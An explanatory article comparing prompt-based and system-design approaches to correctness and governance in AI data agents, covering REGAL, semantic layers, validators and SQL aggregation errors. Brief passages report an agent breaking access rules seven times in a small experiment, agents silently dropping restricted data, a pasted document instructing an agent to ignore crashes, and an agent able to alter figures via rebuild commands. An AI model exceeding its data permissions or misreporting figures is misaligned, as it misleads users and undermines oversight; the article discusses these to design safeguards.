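# Prompts or System Design: Where AI Data Agents Get Their Correctness and Governance

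## What is the choice between prompts and system design?

An AI data agent is a language model that answers questions from an organisation's own records, such as how much a company sold last month or how many support cases remain open. Most of these records are stored in relational databases, which hold data in tables: each row is one thing (an order, a customer) and each column is one fact about it. People and programs get answers from a database by running queries, usually written in SQL, a formal language that few people outside technical jobs can write. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of "How many orders were placed in 2023?", which becomes `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM Orders WHERE year = 2023;`. Here "how many" becomes a count and "in 2023" becomes a condition on the year column. Using a language model to do this translation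 is called text-to-SQL, and the SQL it produces is called a generated query.

The model becomes an agent when it works in steps and acts through tools. The definition in Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from one of the large AI developers, is simply a language model using tools in a loop. A tool is a piece of software that the model can call, for instance a program that runs a query and returns the rows. Under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, each tool has a name, a description and a list of the inputs it accepts, and the model chooses when to call it. Everything the model reads at run time makes up its prompt in the broad sense: the user's question, the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions, any documents, the results of earlier calls. (Anthropic prefers "context" for this whole and keeps "prompt" for the instructions.)

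Ordinary software is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output, but a model's output can vary. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* contrasts a function that fetches the weather in New York the same way at every call with an agent that, asked whether to bring an umbrella, might call the weather tool, answer from general knowledge or ask which city the user means. When a company wants its data agent to follow a rule, the choice between prompts and system design is therefore whether to write the rule into the prompt, where the model will probably apply it, or build it into software, which applies it every time.

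The choice between prompts and system design matters more for databases than for documents. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (Ahmed, 2026) contrasts a question about a company's return policy, which an agent can answer by finding the right passage, with "How many open orders does Acme Corp have?" No document contains that number. The agent has to run a query to get it, so a mistake in the query makes the number wrong, and most users cannot read the SQL to find the mistake.

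### Three tasks behind every figure

Aggregation turns many rows into one number, as when a shopkeeper adds up the day's receipts to get the takings. The usual mistake is to misread the grain of the data, meaning what one row stands for. For example, a receipt with five lines is one sale, but anyone who counts lines will report five sales.

If the shop has two branches, somebody has to convert their records to the same fields, units and meanings before adding them together. This step is called schema harmonisation. For example, one branch might record prices with tax and the other without, or one might write the third of April as 3/4 and the other as 4/3.

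The third task is to define what the number measures, such as whether refunds are subtracted from "sales" and whether cancelled orders count. A metric definition gives the approved answer to such questions, along with the formula, the filters and the permitted breakdowns. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (Rumiantsau and Fokeev, 2026) gives typical entries: revenue is the sales amount from the online-sales table, excluding cancelled orders, and inventory is the latest daily snapshot. Adding up thirty daily stock counts instead would count the same tin of paint thirty times.

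An organisation's semantic layer consists of its metric definitions, its dimensions (such as region, month and product) and the permitted joins between tables. Rumiantsau and Fokeev, who work at Cube, a company that sells semantic layers, distinguish two forms. In the context form, the layer is a document that goes into the model's prompt. In the compiled form, which they call the runtime form, the layer is code that software turns into queries. Both forms can contain the same knowledge, but they differ in what happens when the model misreads it.

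### The claim in the REGAL paper

In *REGAL*, Agrawal (2026) argues for taking all three tasks away from the model. Agrawal, an engineer at Adobe, wrote about telemetry, the data that software teams collect on crashes, releases and bug reports, but the argument applies more widely. In the proposed design, version-controlled software (software with every change recorded) cleans the data and calculates the figures beforehand, and the agent picks from a list of ready metrics. Agrawal concludes that when such software handles aggregation, schema harmonisation and metric definition, "correctness and governance shift from prompt design to system design". Agrawal adds that in regulated settings, or where mistakes would disrupt operations, these constraints "may be preferable to fully generative query access", which lets the agent write any query.

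The first of these statements is close to true by definition. If the revenue formula is in code, a badly worded prompt can no longer change it. Some prompt design is still needed, because the model has to read a description of each metric to choose one. Whoever maintains the software can also get the formula wrong, and then every answer that uses the formula is wrong in the same way.

The second statement is a judgement about which arrangement is better, but Agrawal says only that the constraints "may" be preferable in certain settings. This caution fits the evidence, a prototype and a case study with a few engineers. Agrawal lists as a limitation that the prototype was not compared with a full text-to-SQL system under identical conditions, and acknowledges that the design prioritizes determinism and governance over the widest possible range of queries.

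### Correctness and governance

Agrawal's sentence covers both correctness and governance, but a figure can have one without the other. Correctness means that the figure is right, while governance means that the person asking had permission to see it and that someone else can later trace how it was produced and reproduce it. A nationwide revenue total may be accurate to the cent even though the regional manager who asked for it had no permission to see it. A figure from a faulty formula can also pass every permission check, leave a complete log and come out the same on every run.

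In a small experiment, Ahmed gave two agents the same 21 questions on synthetic data, under four access roles. One agent translated each question into a query and ran it. The other first put the question through permission and validity checks. Both were right on 90% of the questions they chose to answer, but the first agent broke the access rules seven times and the second never did. The exact numbers are weak evidence because there were only 21 artificial questions, but the pattern is still a reason not to judge a data agent only by its accuracy on the questions it answers.

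### One question, five arrangements

The options are easiest to compare on a single question. *GROUND* (Pillai, 2026) tests data agents on invented records from a network of car dealerships. One user, the manager of the West region, asks, "What was service revenue last month?" The approved definition of service revenue adds up the labour and parts that customers paid for, across all repair order lines that pass four filters: the order is closed, the customer is retail, the line has been posted and the dealer is active. A row-level security rule, which limits the table rows a given user may see, restricts this manager to dealers in the West. The test sets the current date at 5 July 2026, so "last month" is June.

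| Arrangement | The model decides | Software decides |
|---|---|---|
| Schema only | What the question means, the formula, the filters, the joins and whose data to include | Whether the SQL is valid enough to run |
| Definitions in the prompt | How to apply the definitions, and the whole query | Whether the SQL is valid enough to run |
| Generated query with a validator | What the question means, and the text of the query | Whether the query obeys the rules and may run |
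| Compiled query | Which metric, dimensions and filters fit the question | The formula, the joins and the SQL |
| Fixed set of metric tools | Which tool to call, with which inputs | The figure itself, and which figures are on offer |

**With only the schema**, meaning the structure of the tables, the model in Pillai's test wrote a query that ran without errors. It added up the right two columns and picked the right month. But it left out all four filters and didn't use the table of dealers, so its total could include unfinished orders, non-retail customers and every region in the country. The manager would have received a plausible number with no warning, which is a silent error, and the query also drew on other regions' data. A better model would not necessarily have helped, because the column names don't show that the company counts only closed orders.

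**Definitions in the prompt.** When the prompt includes the approved definition, the model can copy the four filters into its query. But the model still writes the query itself, and no software checks it against the definition. Pillai's version supplied the definitions but not the access rule, so the model had no source for the restriction to the West. A company could add the rule to the prompt, and the model would usually follow it, but nothing would catch a query that broke it.

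**A generated query with a validator.** GROUND, the system Pillai proposes, puts the definitions and the manager's access rule into the prompt, then adds a validator, software that inspects each generated query before it runs. The validator checks that the tables and columns exist, the formula matches the approved one, the joins and grain are right, the required filters and the access rule are present, and the query does not read far more data than it needs. If a check fails, the model receives a list of the faults and has up to three attempts to repair the query or decline to answer. For the manager's question, the resulting query had all four filters, joined the dealer table and fixed the region to West. The model still wrote the whole query, and it still decides matters that no check covers, such as whether a request is too vague to answer.

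The access rule also changes what the figure means, because the manager asked for service revenue and gets only the West's. Ahmed points out that an agent gives a plausible but misleading answer if it drops the forbidden part of a request without saying so, so the reply should mention the restriction.

**A compiled query.** The model no longer writes SQL. For the manager's question, it would submit only the metric, service revenue, and the period, last month. An engine then builds the query, taking the formula, the joins and the four filters from the stored definition. Ganz and Perigaud (2026), in *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, describe an engine of this kind made by their employer, dbt Labs, and say that the query is guaranteed to be correct if the model picks the right metric and dimensions. This guarantee holds only if the stored definition is right. The engine, however, can answer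 only questions that the definitions cover.

*Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (Ai, 2026) narrows the model's part further. The model quotes phrases from the question and chooses among options that software retrieves for it. It cannot name a table, a column or a join, and the engine rejects any option that the model invents. Ai nevertheless calls this "not a proof of business correctness", because the model may choose an interpretation that is permitted but wrong. If the manager had meant all service income, including warranty work, the query would run correctly but calculate a different figure from the one the manager wanted. Compilation alone also doesn't enforce the access rule. Someone has to build the step in which the engine uses the manager's login to restrict the query to the West.

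**A fixed set of metric tools.** In REGAL, engineers declare each metric once, software generates a tool from the declaration, and the data behind the tool is already clean and aggregated. An agent serving the manager might find a tool for monthly service revenue and would only have to select it and fill in the month. Pillai's definition lets users break service revenue down by dealer, service advisor or vehicle make, and a compiling engine can combine these on request, but with fixed tools the manager gets a breakdown by advisor only if someone has provided for it. REGAL allows or refuses each tool call according to the user's identity and the category of the metric, which would keep the manager out of payroll figures. Restricting the manager to figures for the West takes more, because the same tool must then return different figures to different managers.

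### A scale with many positions

Real systems can also fall between these five. *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (2026) describes QUVI, an agent that sends its choice of metrics and dimensions to a compiling engine, reads the returned SQL and then writes the final query itself, because the engine cannot express every question. QUVI is part compiled and part generated. By February 2026 it ranked first on all three tracks of Spider 2.0, a demanding text-to-SQL benchmark. A single company can also use several of these approaches at once. Ganz and Perigaud recommend the compiled route for board figures and auditors, with text-to-SQL as the fallback for exploratory questions that the definitions do not cover.

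The same knowledge can sit at different points on the scale. In *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?*, Ye (2026) supplied the fee rules of a payments business as a long text in the prompt, entries that the agent looks up one at a time, and database views, which are stored queries with the rules already worked in. For Ye, the important difference is who turns the meaning into a query, and when. A person writes a view in advance for anticipated questions, whereas a model given a written description writes a new query for each question. The description covers whatever users ask within the domain, but this approach fails when the model misapplies a rule.

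Correctness and governance can be handled in different places. In Ahmed's reference design, a model may generate the query, but the service that executes it enforces the access policy again, so the query text cannot expand the data a user sees. A company could therefore put the revenue formula in the prompt and still use software to restrict the West manager to data from the West.

This affects how much the REGAL conclusion covers. "Fully generative query access" describes the top of the table, and REGAL is at the bottom. Agrawal objects that a text-to-SQL query may scan without limit or expose sensitive fields "unless a robust sandbox and query-validation layer is present". A system that meets this condition combines a generated query with a validator. Agrawal's main objection to such a system is its complexity, since the extra layers need building and free-form queries make audit trails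 and access control harder to manage.

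## How does a fixed computation layer produce an answer?

Agrawal avoids these extra layers by having software calculate every figure before anyone asks for it. The case study in the REGAL paper begins with the question "Why did the iOS crash rate spike yesterday?" Agrawal publishes no numbers for it, so the ones below are invented. Suppose an iPhone app had 400,000 sessions (single uses of the app) on both Monday 9 March and Tuesday 10 March, and crashed 600 times on Monday and 1,200 times on Tuesday. When an engineer asks the agent the question on Wednesday morning, software has already calculated the crash rates for both days.

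### From raw records to a daily figure

The computation layer, the version-controlled software that prepares the figures, first fetches records from their source systems. For a software team, these are the code repository, the build and release pipeline, the issue tracker and the monitoring services. Agrawal's prototype fetches from several of them in parallel, and how fast it can fetch depends on how many requests each service accepts.

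Fetching jobs sometimes fail halfway and have to start again, so running one twice must give the same result as running it once. Agrawal therefore requires upserts, which insert a record if its stable identifier is new and overwrite the old copy if it isn't. If Tuesday's job loads 500 of the 1,200 crash reports, stops, and restarts from the beginning, a loader that only adds rows would leave 1,700 crashes in the database and a rate of 4.25 per 1,000 sessions. With upserts, the second run overwrites the 500 reports and the total is 1,200.

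The records then pass through three stages, Bronze, Silver and Gold, known as the medallion architecture. Bronze archives the records exactly as they arrived, and no later step may alter that archive. Schema harmonisation happens in Silver. In Agrawal's example, one system may record when someone merged a code change and another when someone resolved a ticket, and Silver converts both to a single event timestamp. The crash question also needs a common time zone so that "yesterday" means the same day for every record. For example, a crash at 11 p.m. on Monday in California happens on Tuesday in London.

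Gold contains the finished figures. For Tuesday, software counts the iOS crashes, divides them by the sessions and saves one record with 1,200 crashes, 400,000 sessions and a rate of 3.0 crashes per 1,000 sessions. Monday's record has a rate of 1.5. Agrawal organises the storage by metric, platform and period because a request will specify all three.

The Bronze archive is useful when a team changes a definition. Suppose the crash reports include frozen screens, 100 on Monday and 200 on Tuesday, and the team decides to stop counting them. If the new rule applied only from Tuesday, the chart would show a rise of two thirds, from 600 to 1,000, even though crashes doubled under either rule. REGAL versions its rules and keeps the raw records, so software can recompute the whole history under the new rule and get 500 for Monday and 1,000 for Tuesday.

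Recomputing changes Tuesday's rate to 2.5, so it no longer matches any report that quoted 3.0. To explain the difference later, the team has to keep the old version of the rule and record which version each answer used.

Automatic alerts use the same Gold records. When a record changes, the database sends an event and software compares the new figure with a threshold. The database may send the same event twice, so Agrawal's alert software is written to give the same outcome either way. It also uses a margin to stop alerts from flickering on and off. For example, an alert that starts above 2.0 might end only when the rate falls below 1.8. Agrawal shares the records between alerts and the agent because dashboards and alerts in many companies calculate the same metric in different ways. With shared records, an engineer who gets an alert at 3.0 and then asks the agent will get the same figure.

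### From a registry entry to a tool

The model still needs a way to request these figures. REGAL keeps its metric declarations in a metric registry, a version-controlled list that gives each metric's meaning, the way to retrieve it and the rules on who may see it. An entry for the crash rate might look like this (the format is invented too):

```yaml
name: crash_rate
version: 3
description: Crashes per 1,000 app sessions, one row per day
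source: gold.app_stability
inputs:
  platform: [ios, android]
  start_date: date
  end_date: date
returns: [date, crashes, sessions, per_1000_sessions]
access: stability_metrics
cache_seconds: 300
```

A compiler, a program that translates one form of code into another, reads the entry and generates a tool called `get_crash_rate`. It copies the description and the permitted inputs into the text the model sees, and writes the function that fetches the Gold record. The tool can also include the `returns` line, because the Model Context Protocol lets a tool declare the structure of its results and requires the server to follow it. The compiler generates a separate tool for each metric in the registry.

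The last two lines of the entry are instructions to software, so the model never has to follow them. At each call, the server checks permissions using the category in the `access` line. The Model Context Protocol also lets a server show different tools to callers with different permissions, so a contractor might never learn that the crash tool exists. The server still needs to check each call even when it hides tools, and the protocol requires servers to have access controls and validate all inputs.

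The caching rule lets the server reuse a result for five minutes, which helps when an agent working through a problem requests the same metric several times. Agrawal also wants every call logged at this boundary, where the log can show which metric a user requested and with what inputs.

### Tool drift

Without a registry, an engineer would write the tool's description, list of inputs and code separately. As people edit them, the three can stop matching, which Agrawal calls tool drift. Suppose a hand-written tool returns the crash rate as a percentage and is described that way. Somebody later changes the code to return crashes per 1,000 sessions but forgets to update the description. The tool now returns 3.0 for Tuesday, and the model reports a crash rate of 3% when the true rate is 0.3%. No error appears, because the code still runs.

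Such mismatches are common in public tools. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, collected 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers and used a language model to compare each description with the code behind it. They found a mismatch in 9.93% of the tools, and 35% of the servers had at least one. Another 11.3% of the tools had no description. One tool was described as running SQL queries "safely" on a salaries database, but its code ran any SQL it received and saved the changes. Another was described as providing weather forecasts, but its code looked up exchange rates.

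The checker agreed with human reviewers on about 97% of 400 hand-labelled tools, so the overall figure is probably close. But the tools came from Python servers in public marketplaces, and a company's internal metric tools may be better or worse. Shi and colleagues attribute some of the mismatches to outdated documentation and to features that changed after someone described them, while others may be deliberate. A tool's stated inputs can also stop matching its code. *Repairing Model Context Protocol Software* (2026) gives the example of a server that advertises one set of inputs while the function behind the tool expects another.

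Compilation removes almost all of this second kind of drift. The compiler generates both the advertised version and the working version of an input from the same line in the registry, so an engineer who renames the input there changes both.

The description is harder to protect because the compiler copies the sentence "Crashes per 1,000 app sessions" without checking whether it is true. If somebody changes the Gold calculation to percentages but not the registry entry, the error from the hand-written tool returns. Keeping the description next to the code doesn't guarantee that they agree, since many of the tools in the study by Shi and colleagues took their descriptions from comments directly beside the code. A company can reduce this risk by making the unit a field that both the calculation and the description use, or by testing each tool against known data. Agrawal claims only that compilation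 mitigates drift, and lists formal checks that tools match their definitions as future work.

A client may also keep using an old list of tools after a new release. An example in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) lets the client reuse its saved list for five minutes, although a server can notify the client when the list changes.

### Asking why the crash rate rose

On Wednesday morning, the model reads the engineer's question and the tool descriptions, chooses `get_crash_rate` and works out that "yesterday" means 10 March. It includes the day before for comparison. In shortened form, the call is:

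```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "get_crash_rate",
    "arguments": {
      "platform": "ios",
      "start_date": "2026-03-09",
      "end_date": "2026-03-10"
    }
  }
}
```

The server checks the engineer's permissions and the inputs, fetches the two Gold records and returns them:

```json
{
  "structuredContent": [
    {"date": "2026-03-09", "crashes": 600,
     "sessions": 400000, "per_1000_sessions": 1.5},
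    {"date": "2026-03-10", "crashes": 1200,
     "sessions": 400000, "per_1000_sessions": 3.0}
  ]
}
```

This confirms the spike but not its cause. In Agrawal's account, the agent also calls a tool for recent deployments. In this example, the tool might return a single iOS release, version 8.2, at 6 a.m. on Tuesday. The model could then reply, "The iOS crash rate doubled yesterday, from 1.5 to 3.0 per 1,000 sessions, with no change in usage. Version 8.2 came out that morning and is the most likely cause."

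The software calculated every number in this reply, but the model supplied the word "likeliest". To test the explanation, the engineer needs the crash rate for each version of the app. Suppose the old version and 8.2 each had 200,000 sessions on Tuesday. If the old version had 300 crashes and 8.2 had 900, their rates were 1.5 and 4.5 crashes per 1,000 sessions. The old version's rate would be unchanged, and the engineer would have good reason to suspect the release. If each version had 600 crashes, both rates were 3.0 and the cause is probably something else, perhaps a server that both versions use. The sample tool has no input for the version, so somebody would have to add one, along with the Gold records behind it. Agrawal suggests building causal models into the Gold stage, but only as future research.

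### Non-interference

None of the model's text affected the figure of 3.0. Agrawal calls this non-interference, meaning that the model may read computed results but cannot change how they are computed. If the engineer had insisted that the true rate was 2.0, or had pasted in a document with instructions to ignore crashes on older phones, a new call would still return 3.0, though the model could misreport it.

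Agrawal writes the property as a derivative, which measures how much one quantity changes when another changes slightly. The notation is informal, since a model's text can't be increased by a small amount. A plainer version is *G = Tᵥ(B)*, where *B* is the raw data in Bronze, *Tᵥ* is version *v* of the calculation and *G* is the resulting Gold record. The model's output doesn't appear on the right-hand side and is used only afterwards, to choose which part of *G* to request.

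A fixed computation layer depends on the agent having no other route to the calculation. Some tool servers offer one. dbt Labs' *Available tools*, which lists what an agent can do through the company's server, includes commands that rebuild tables and warns that they could modify data models and objects in the warehouse. An agent with both those commands and a metric tool could change a figure and then read it back.

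### What the prototype showed

Agrawal built a prototype on ordinary server hardware, connected it to several sources of telemetry and tried it on investigations like the one above. An engineer would normally filter a monitoring dashboard, look up recent releases, read tickets and change logs, and compare the results across several screens. With the agent, the engineer could do the same investigation in one conversation. Agrawal doesn't present this as a controlled user study because it involved so few engineers and scenarios.

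It's also unclear how much of this benefit came from the fixed calculations. The engineers saved effort because someone had gathered the data from separate systems into one place, so an agent that wrote its own SQL over the same Gold tables would have spared them the same dashboards.

The prototype fetched aggregated figures in under a second when the Gold data fitted in memory, and most of the waiting time came from the model. It also needed far fewer tokens, the pieces of text that models read and providers charge for, than an agent that reads raw logs. If each of Tuesday's 1,200 crash reports ran to 500 tokens, reading them all would take 600,000 tokens, whereas two Gold records take perhaps a hundred. Agrawal's simulations also showed a saving, but the paper gives no exact figure. The comparison has little bearing on text-to-SQL, because a generated query can also return just one number.

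Agrawal reports no error rates, such as how often the model chose the wrong tool, filled in the wrong dates or gave a false explanation. The evidence shows that such a system can be built and responds quickly enough to use. Without error rates or a comparison with text-to-SQL, it doesn't show that the answers are correct more often.

### Calculating when the question arrives

Like REGAL's fixed tools, MetricFlow, the dbt Labs engine that Ganz and Perigaud describe, takes the calculation away from the model, and it does so without preparing every figure in advance. According to dbt Labs' *About MetricFlow*, engineers define metrics, dimensions and entities (the columns that link one table to another) in text files. A metric can be simple, such as the sum of one column, or combine other metrics, for instance as a ratio or a running total.

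For the crash example, an engineer could define `crashes` and `sessions` as sums over a table of daily usage, and `crash_rate` as the ratio of the two. This table has one row per day for each build, meaning each compiled copy of the app, and a second table gives the version number of every build. A request for the crash rate by day and version would then be:

```text
mf query --metrics crash_rate --group-by metric_time,build__app_version
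```

From this, MetricFlow would generate SQL that does roughly the following:

```sql
SELECT daily_usage.day, builds.app_version,
       SUM(daily_usage.crashes) * 1.0
         / SUM(daily_usage.sessions) AS crash_rate
FROM daily_usage
LEFT JOIN builds ON daily_usage.build_id = builds.build_id
GROUP BY daily_usage.day, builds.app_version;
```

The engineer now has the breakdown that the fixed tool couldn't provide. According to MetricFlow's project page, the engine compiles the request into a plan of steps, then optimises the plan and translates it into the particular database's dialect.

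The engine also chooses the joins, using the type of key on each side. Many rows in the usage table can share a build, while the builds table has exactly one row for each build, so joining usage to builds adds a version number to every usage row and doesn't change the totals. Joining builds to usage would turn a build with thirty days of usage into thirty rows, and a sum of download sizes would then count a 100-megabyte build as 3,000 megabytes. This is called a fan-out join, and dbt Labs' *Joins* lists it among the combinations that MetricFlow doesn't allow.

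Before running a query, MetricFlow has the database check that the tables and columns exist and that the database supports the functions in the SQL. MetricFlow allows at most two consecutive joins to reach a dimension, to avoid ambiguity when several join paths lead to the same data. Because of that limit, it could not answer some questions in Ganz and Perigaud's benchmark until they added three pre-joined tables.

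Calculating on request also helps with ratios. If a Sunday had 100 crashes in 100,000 sessions, its rate would be 1.0. Averaging that with the Tuesday's rate of 3.0 gives 2.0, but the correct combined rate is 1,300 crashes in 500,000 sessions, or 2.6. MetricFlow sums the crashes and the sessions separately before dividing. An agent with only REGAL's daily records would have to do this arithmetic itself, unless an engineer had supplied a tool for longer periods.

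An agent reaches MetricFlow through a few general tools. According to dbt Labs, it can list the metrics, look up their dimensions, run a metric query or read the compiled SQL without running it. The number of tools stays the same however many metrics the company defines, whereas in REGAL it grows with the registry. But the server that provides these tools also has one that executes SQL written by the model, limited to a single read-only query, and another that generates SQL from a question. Whether the model is confined to approved metrics therefore depends on which tools the company turns on. dbt Labs also warns that the tools on its hosted server can change without notice, and advises anyone who needs a fixed set to run a chosen version of the server themselves.

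A definition can be wrong even when all of it is in one place. An example in dbt's documentation defines a metric called `food_revenue_per_customer`, which divides revenue from food orders by the number of distinct customers. The name matches the formula, but the description is "Revenue from food orders from returning customers" and the label is "Food % of order total". A model that relied on the label could report an amount of money per customer as a percentage, even though the engine had calculated the formula correctly.

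ThoughtSpot, another analytics vendor, lets the model write something closer to a full query. Its paper *SQL-Shaped Intent* describes a design in which the model writes a statement that looks like SQL but uses only the business names that analysts have approved. Software converts this statement, which never runs on the database, into a specification. An engine then writes the real query, adding the joins and the user's row-level security.

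ThoughtSpot chose this approach because its earlier, simpler notation couldn't express some questions that the engine could answer, such as which customers spent less than last year, ranked by the size of the drop. The compiler rejects statements it cannot match to the definitions. ThoughtSpot acknowledges that the user may get "a wrong-but-governed answer" if the model writes a valid statement that doesn't match the question.

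### A governed interface with measured errors

*Beyond Text-to-SQL* (Singh, Kavehzadeh et al., 2026) supplies some of the accuracy figures missing from the REGAL paper. It describes Analytic Agent, a system from the business phone software company Dialpad that answers questions about calls, messages and meetings. The model sends requests to the company's analytics API, an interface through which one program asks another for data in a fixed format, and has no direct access to the database. The paper gives three reasons for using the API: it keeps each customer's data separate and masks sensitive fields, it applies the same business logic in every product, and it already has validation, logging and caching.

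Singh and colleagues give the example "Show weekly average handle time for the Seattle support team over the last quarter". The agent first matches "Seattle support team" to an actual group, searching only among groups the user may access, and then checks the permission. Next it picks the part of the API that returns handle times and builds a request. Ordinary code works out the dates of the last quarter, because Singh and colleagues found that the model should not do this. The system then validates the request, runs it, retries if necessary and draws a line chart.

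Some rules are still in the prompt. The sample prompt for the model that builds requests specifies which part of the API handles rankings and which handles trends, how to label columns, and that a request for a single day must use the next day as its end date. The model also fills in the fields, filters, grouping and sort order. This is similar to writing a small SQL query, and the model can make more kinds of mistakes than one that only chooses a metric and two dates.

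For the evaluation, two software engineers and two data scientists spent 300 hours preparing 90 questions, each with a correct API request. Two other language models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, judged the answers. They accepted an answer only if the value, the group of people it covered, the dates and the filters all matched.

| Model | Requests that ran | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.67% | 77.22% |
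| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.44% | 71.67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 44.44% | 16.12% |

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, 87 of the 90 requests ran, but only about 70 of the answers were correct. So roughly one in five requests that ran gave the user a wrong answer, even though they went through the approved interface. Singh and colleagues print a sample verdict in which the agent reported 8,905 calls when the correct figure was 5,646. They observe that a request can pass validation even when its choice of interface, group or dates is subtly wrong.

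These models date from 2025, and current ones would probably do better. The test also had no text-to-SQL system for comparison, so it can't show whether the API reduced the number of errors or by how much. Dialpad put the system into production with Gemini 2.5 Flash because it was faster and cheaper than Pro, though slightly less accurate.

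## What goes wrong when a model writes the query?

Dialpad's agent could choose the wrong team or dates, but it never had to write a join or a sum. A model that writes its own SQL has to write both, and the database catches only some of its mistakes. *TAHOE* (2026), a paper on improving text-to-SQL with hints from earlier failures, divides these mistakes into two types. A syntax error, such as a function name the database doesn't recognise, stops the query and produces an error message. With a semantic error, the query runs but returns the wrong data.

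Nearly all of a model's errors can be semantic. In *NL2SQL-BUGs*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) examined the errors that CodeS, a model trained to write SQL, made on two public test sets. On Spider, 168 of its 170 errors were semantic, and on the harder BIRD, 658 of 667 were. An agent can try again when it gets an error message, but a semantic error doesn't produce one.

### Four wrong totals

Suppose a shop has two orders. The first has a shipping fee of 10 and three lines, and the second has a fee of 20 and one line, so the fees add up to 30. The manager asks for total sales and total shipping fees. Prices are in the table of order lines and fees are in the table of orders, so the model joins the two:

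```sql
SELECT SUM(order_lines.price) AS sales,
       SUM(orders.shipping_fee) AS shipping
FROM orders
JOIN order_lines ON order_lines.order_id = orders.order_id;
```

The join makes one row for each line and copies the order's fee into every row:

| Order | Line | Shipping fee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 1 | 3 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | 20 |

The query returns 50 for shipping. The sales figure next to it is correct, which makes the mistake harder to notice.

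This is the fan-out join that MetricFlow blocks. *Grain Theory* (2026) defines it as a join whose result has a finer grain than one of its input tables, here the orders table. The average fee falls from 15 to 12.5 and the highest fee is still 20, so the paper's claim that such a join inflates every aggregate calculated from the coarser table is too strong.

The reliable repair, which *Grain Theory* also recommends, is to add up the lines of each order before joining, so that both sides have one row per order. `SUM(DISTINCT orders.shipping_fee)` is unreliable because it adds each different fee only once. It gives the correct total of 30 here only because the two fees differ. If both orders had a fee of 10, it would return 10 instead of 20.

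The second mistake is adding up stock counts from different days. The shop counts its tins of paint every evening and records 40, 38 and 41 on three days. A model that adds up the column to find how many tins are in stock answers 119, but the shop has 41, the latest count.

A query can also get an average wrong. Customers returned 10 of the 100 units sold of one product and one of the two units sold of another. The return rates are 10% and 50%, which average 30%. But customers returned 11 of the 102 units overall, or 10.8%. The simple average gives the two sales of the second product as much weight as the hundred sales of the first.

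The shop in the last example has four orders worth 100, 150, 50 and 80, and the order for 80 is still open. The company counts only closed orders as revenue, so revenue is 300. A model that doesn't know this rule leaves out the filter for closed orders and reports 380, just as the schema-only query in Pillai's test left out all four of its filters.

### When totals can be combined

The first three mistakes are old, and database researchers study them under the name summarizability. A set of figures is summarizable if combining them gives the same answer as computing it from the original rows. *Controlling the Correctness of Aggregation Operations During Sessions of Interactive Analytic Queries* (Simon, Amann and colleagues, 2021) describes this as comparing a query on the detailed data with a query on already aggregated figures.

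In symbols, split the rows *X* into groups *X₁* to *Xₖ*, apply a function *F* to each group, and combine the results with a function *G*. The combination is correct if

*G(F(X₁), …, F(Xₖ)) = F(X)*.

For a total, *F* and *G* are both sums. For a row count, *F* counts the rows in each group and *G* adds up the counts. No *G* can recover an overall average from the group averages alone, because it also needs the size of each group.

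The classical conditions for summarizability date from the 1990s:

1. **Disjointness:** each item belongs to only one group.
2. **Completeness:** every item belongs to some group.
3. **Compatibility:** the function suits the kind of measure and the dimension along which it combines the figures.

*A Formal Framework of Aggregation* (Lenz and Thalheim, 2009) also requires that the data contain no nulls, which mark missing values. SQL's average skips nulls, so if one of two orders has a shipping fee of 20 and the other has no recorded fee, the average is 20. If the blank means free shipping, the correct average is 10.

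The shipping total breaks disjointness because the first order's fee appears in three rows of the joined table, so the query adds it three times. Distinct counts can break it too. In a small table of American cities, Simon and colleagues count the distinct city names in each state and add up the counts. They get five instead of four because California and Ohio each have a Dublin. Similarly, adding up monthly customer counts counts a person twice if they buy in two months.

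The stock total violates the compatibility condition. Each count belongs to exactly one day and no day is missing, so the first two conditions hold. But stock is the amount on hand at one moment, so adding it across days doesn't give a useful total. The shop can still add the stock of different products or warehouses on the same day. Simon and colleagues apply the same rule to population, which an analyst may add across cities but not across years.

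The average return rate also breaks compatibility, whatever the dimension. In the same table, Simon and colleagues allow only the minimum and maximum of the unemployment rate, because a ratio "cannot be summed or averaged along any dimension". The solution is to sum the numerator and denominator separately before dividing, as MetricFlow does for crash rates.

All three of these totals satisfy completeness, but a join can easily break it. When Simon and colleagues match city populations to a table of stores, Palo Alto disappears because it has no store, and the total for California is too low. An agent's tools can also cut off part of a result. In *Reliable Agentic Data Systems*, Zhang (2026) describes a search that finds 343 accounts but returns only the first 100, so an agent that counts the rows it received will report 100 accounts.

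The revenue figure of 380 satisfies all three conditions. It is the correct total of all four orders, but the company wanted the total of only three. Summarizability covers only whether the arithmetic is sound, so a query can satisfy it and still total the wrong rows.

### Which mistakes models make

In *Understanding, Detecting, and Repairing Real-World In-Context-Learning-Based Text-to-SQL Errors*, Shen, Wan and colleagues (2025) examined 4,602 incorrect queries by hand and sorted the errors into 27 types. Four text-to-SQL systems running on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o wrote the queries to answer test questions from Spider and BIRD. The paper's counts for BIRD add up to 2,620 errors, and the table shows some of the types.

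| Error on BIRD | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong columns or formula in the output | 383 | 14.6% |
| Search for a value the column cannot contain | 233 | 8.9% |
| Wrong choice of tables | 212 | 8.1% |
| Wrong filter | 205 | 7.8% |
| Missing or wrong aggregation or grouping | 44 | 1.7% |
| Count of the wrong thing | 43 | 1.6% |
| No clear type, query needs a complete rewrite | 920 | 35.1% |

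Syntax errors and references to the wrong tables or columns, which usually stop a query, were only about a tenth of the total. Aggregation errors look rare, but some of the 920 unclassified queries may contain them. BIRD also has many questions on subjects like superheroes and trading cards, which don't involve reconciling revenue figures.

For 26.0% of the BIRD errors, a reader could see that the query was wrong without knowing the question. One query looked for the fastest lap speed in a column that stored numbers as text. Text sorts by its first character, so the query ranked 91.610 above 257.320. In another case, the database divided two whole numbers and dropped the fraction, so the query returned 1 instead of 1.416.

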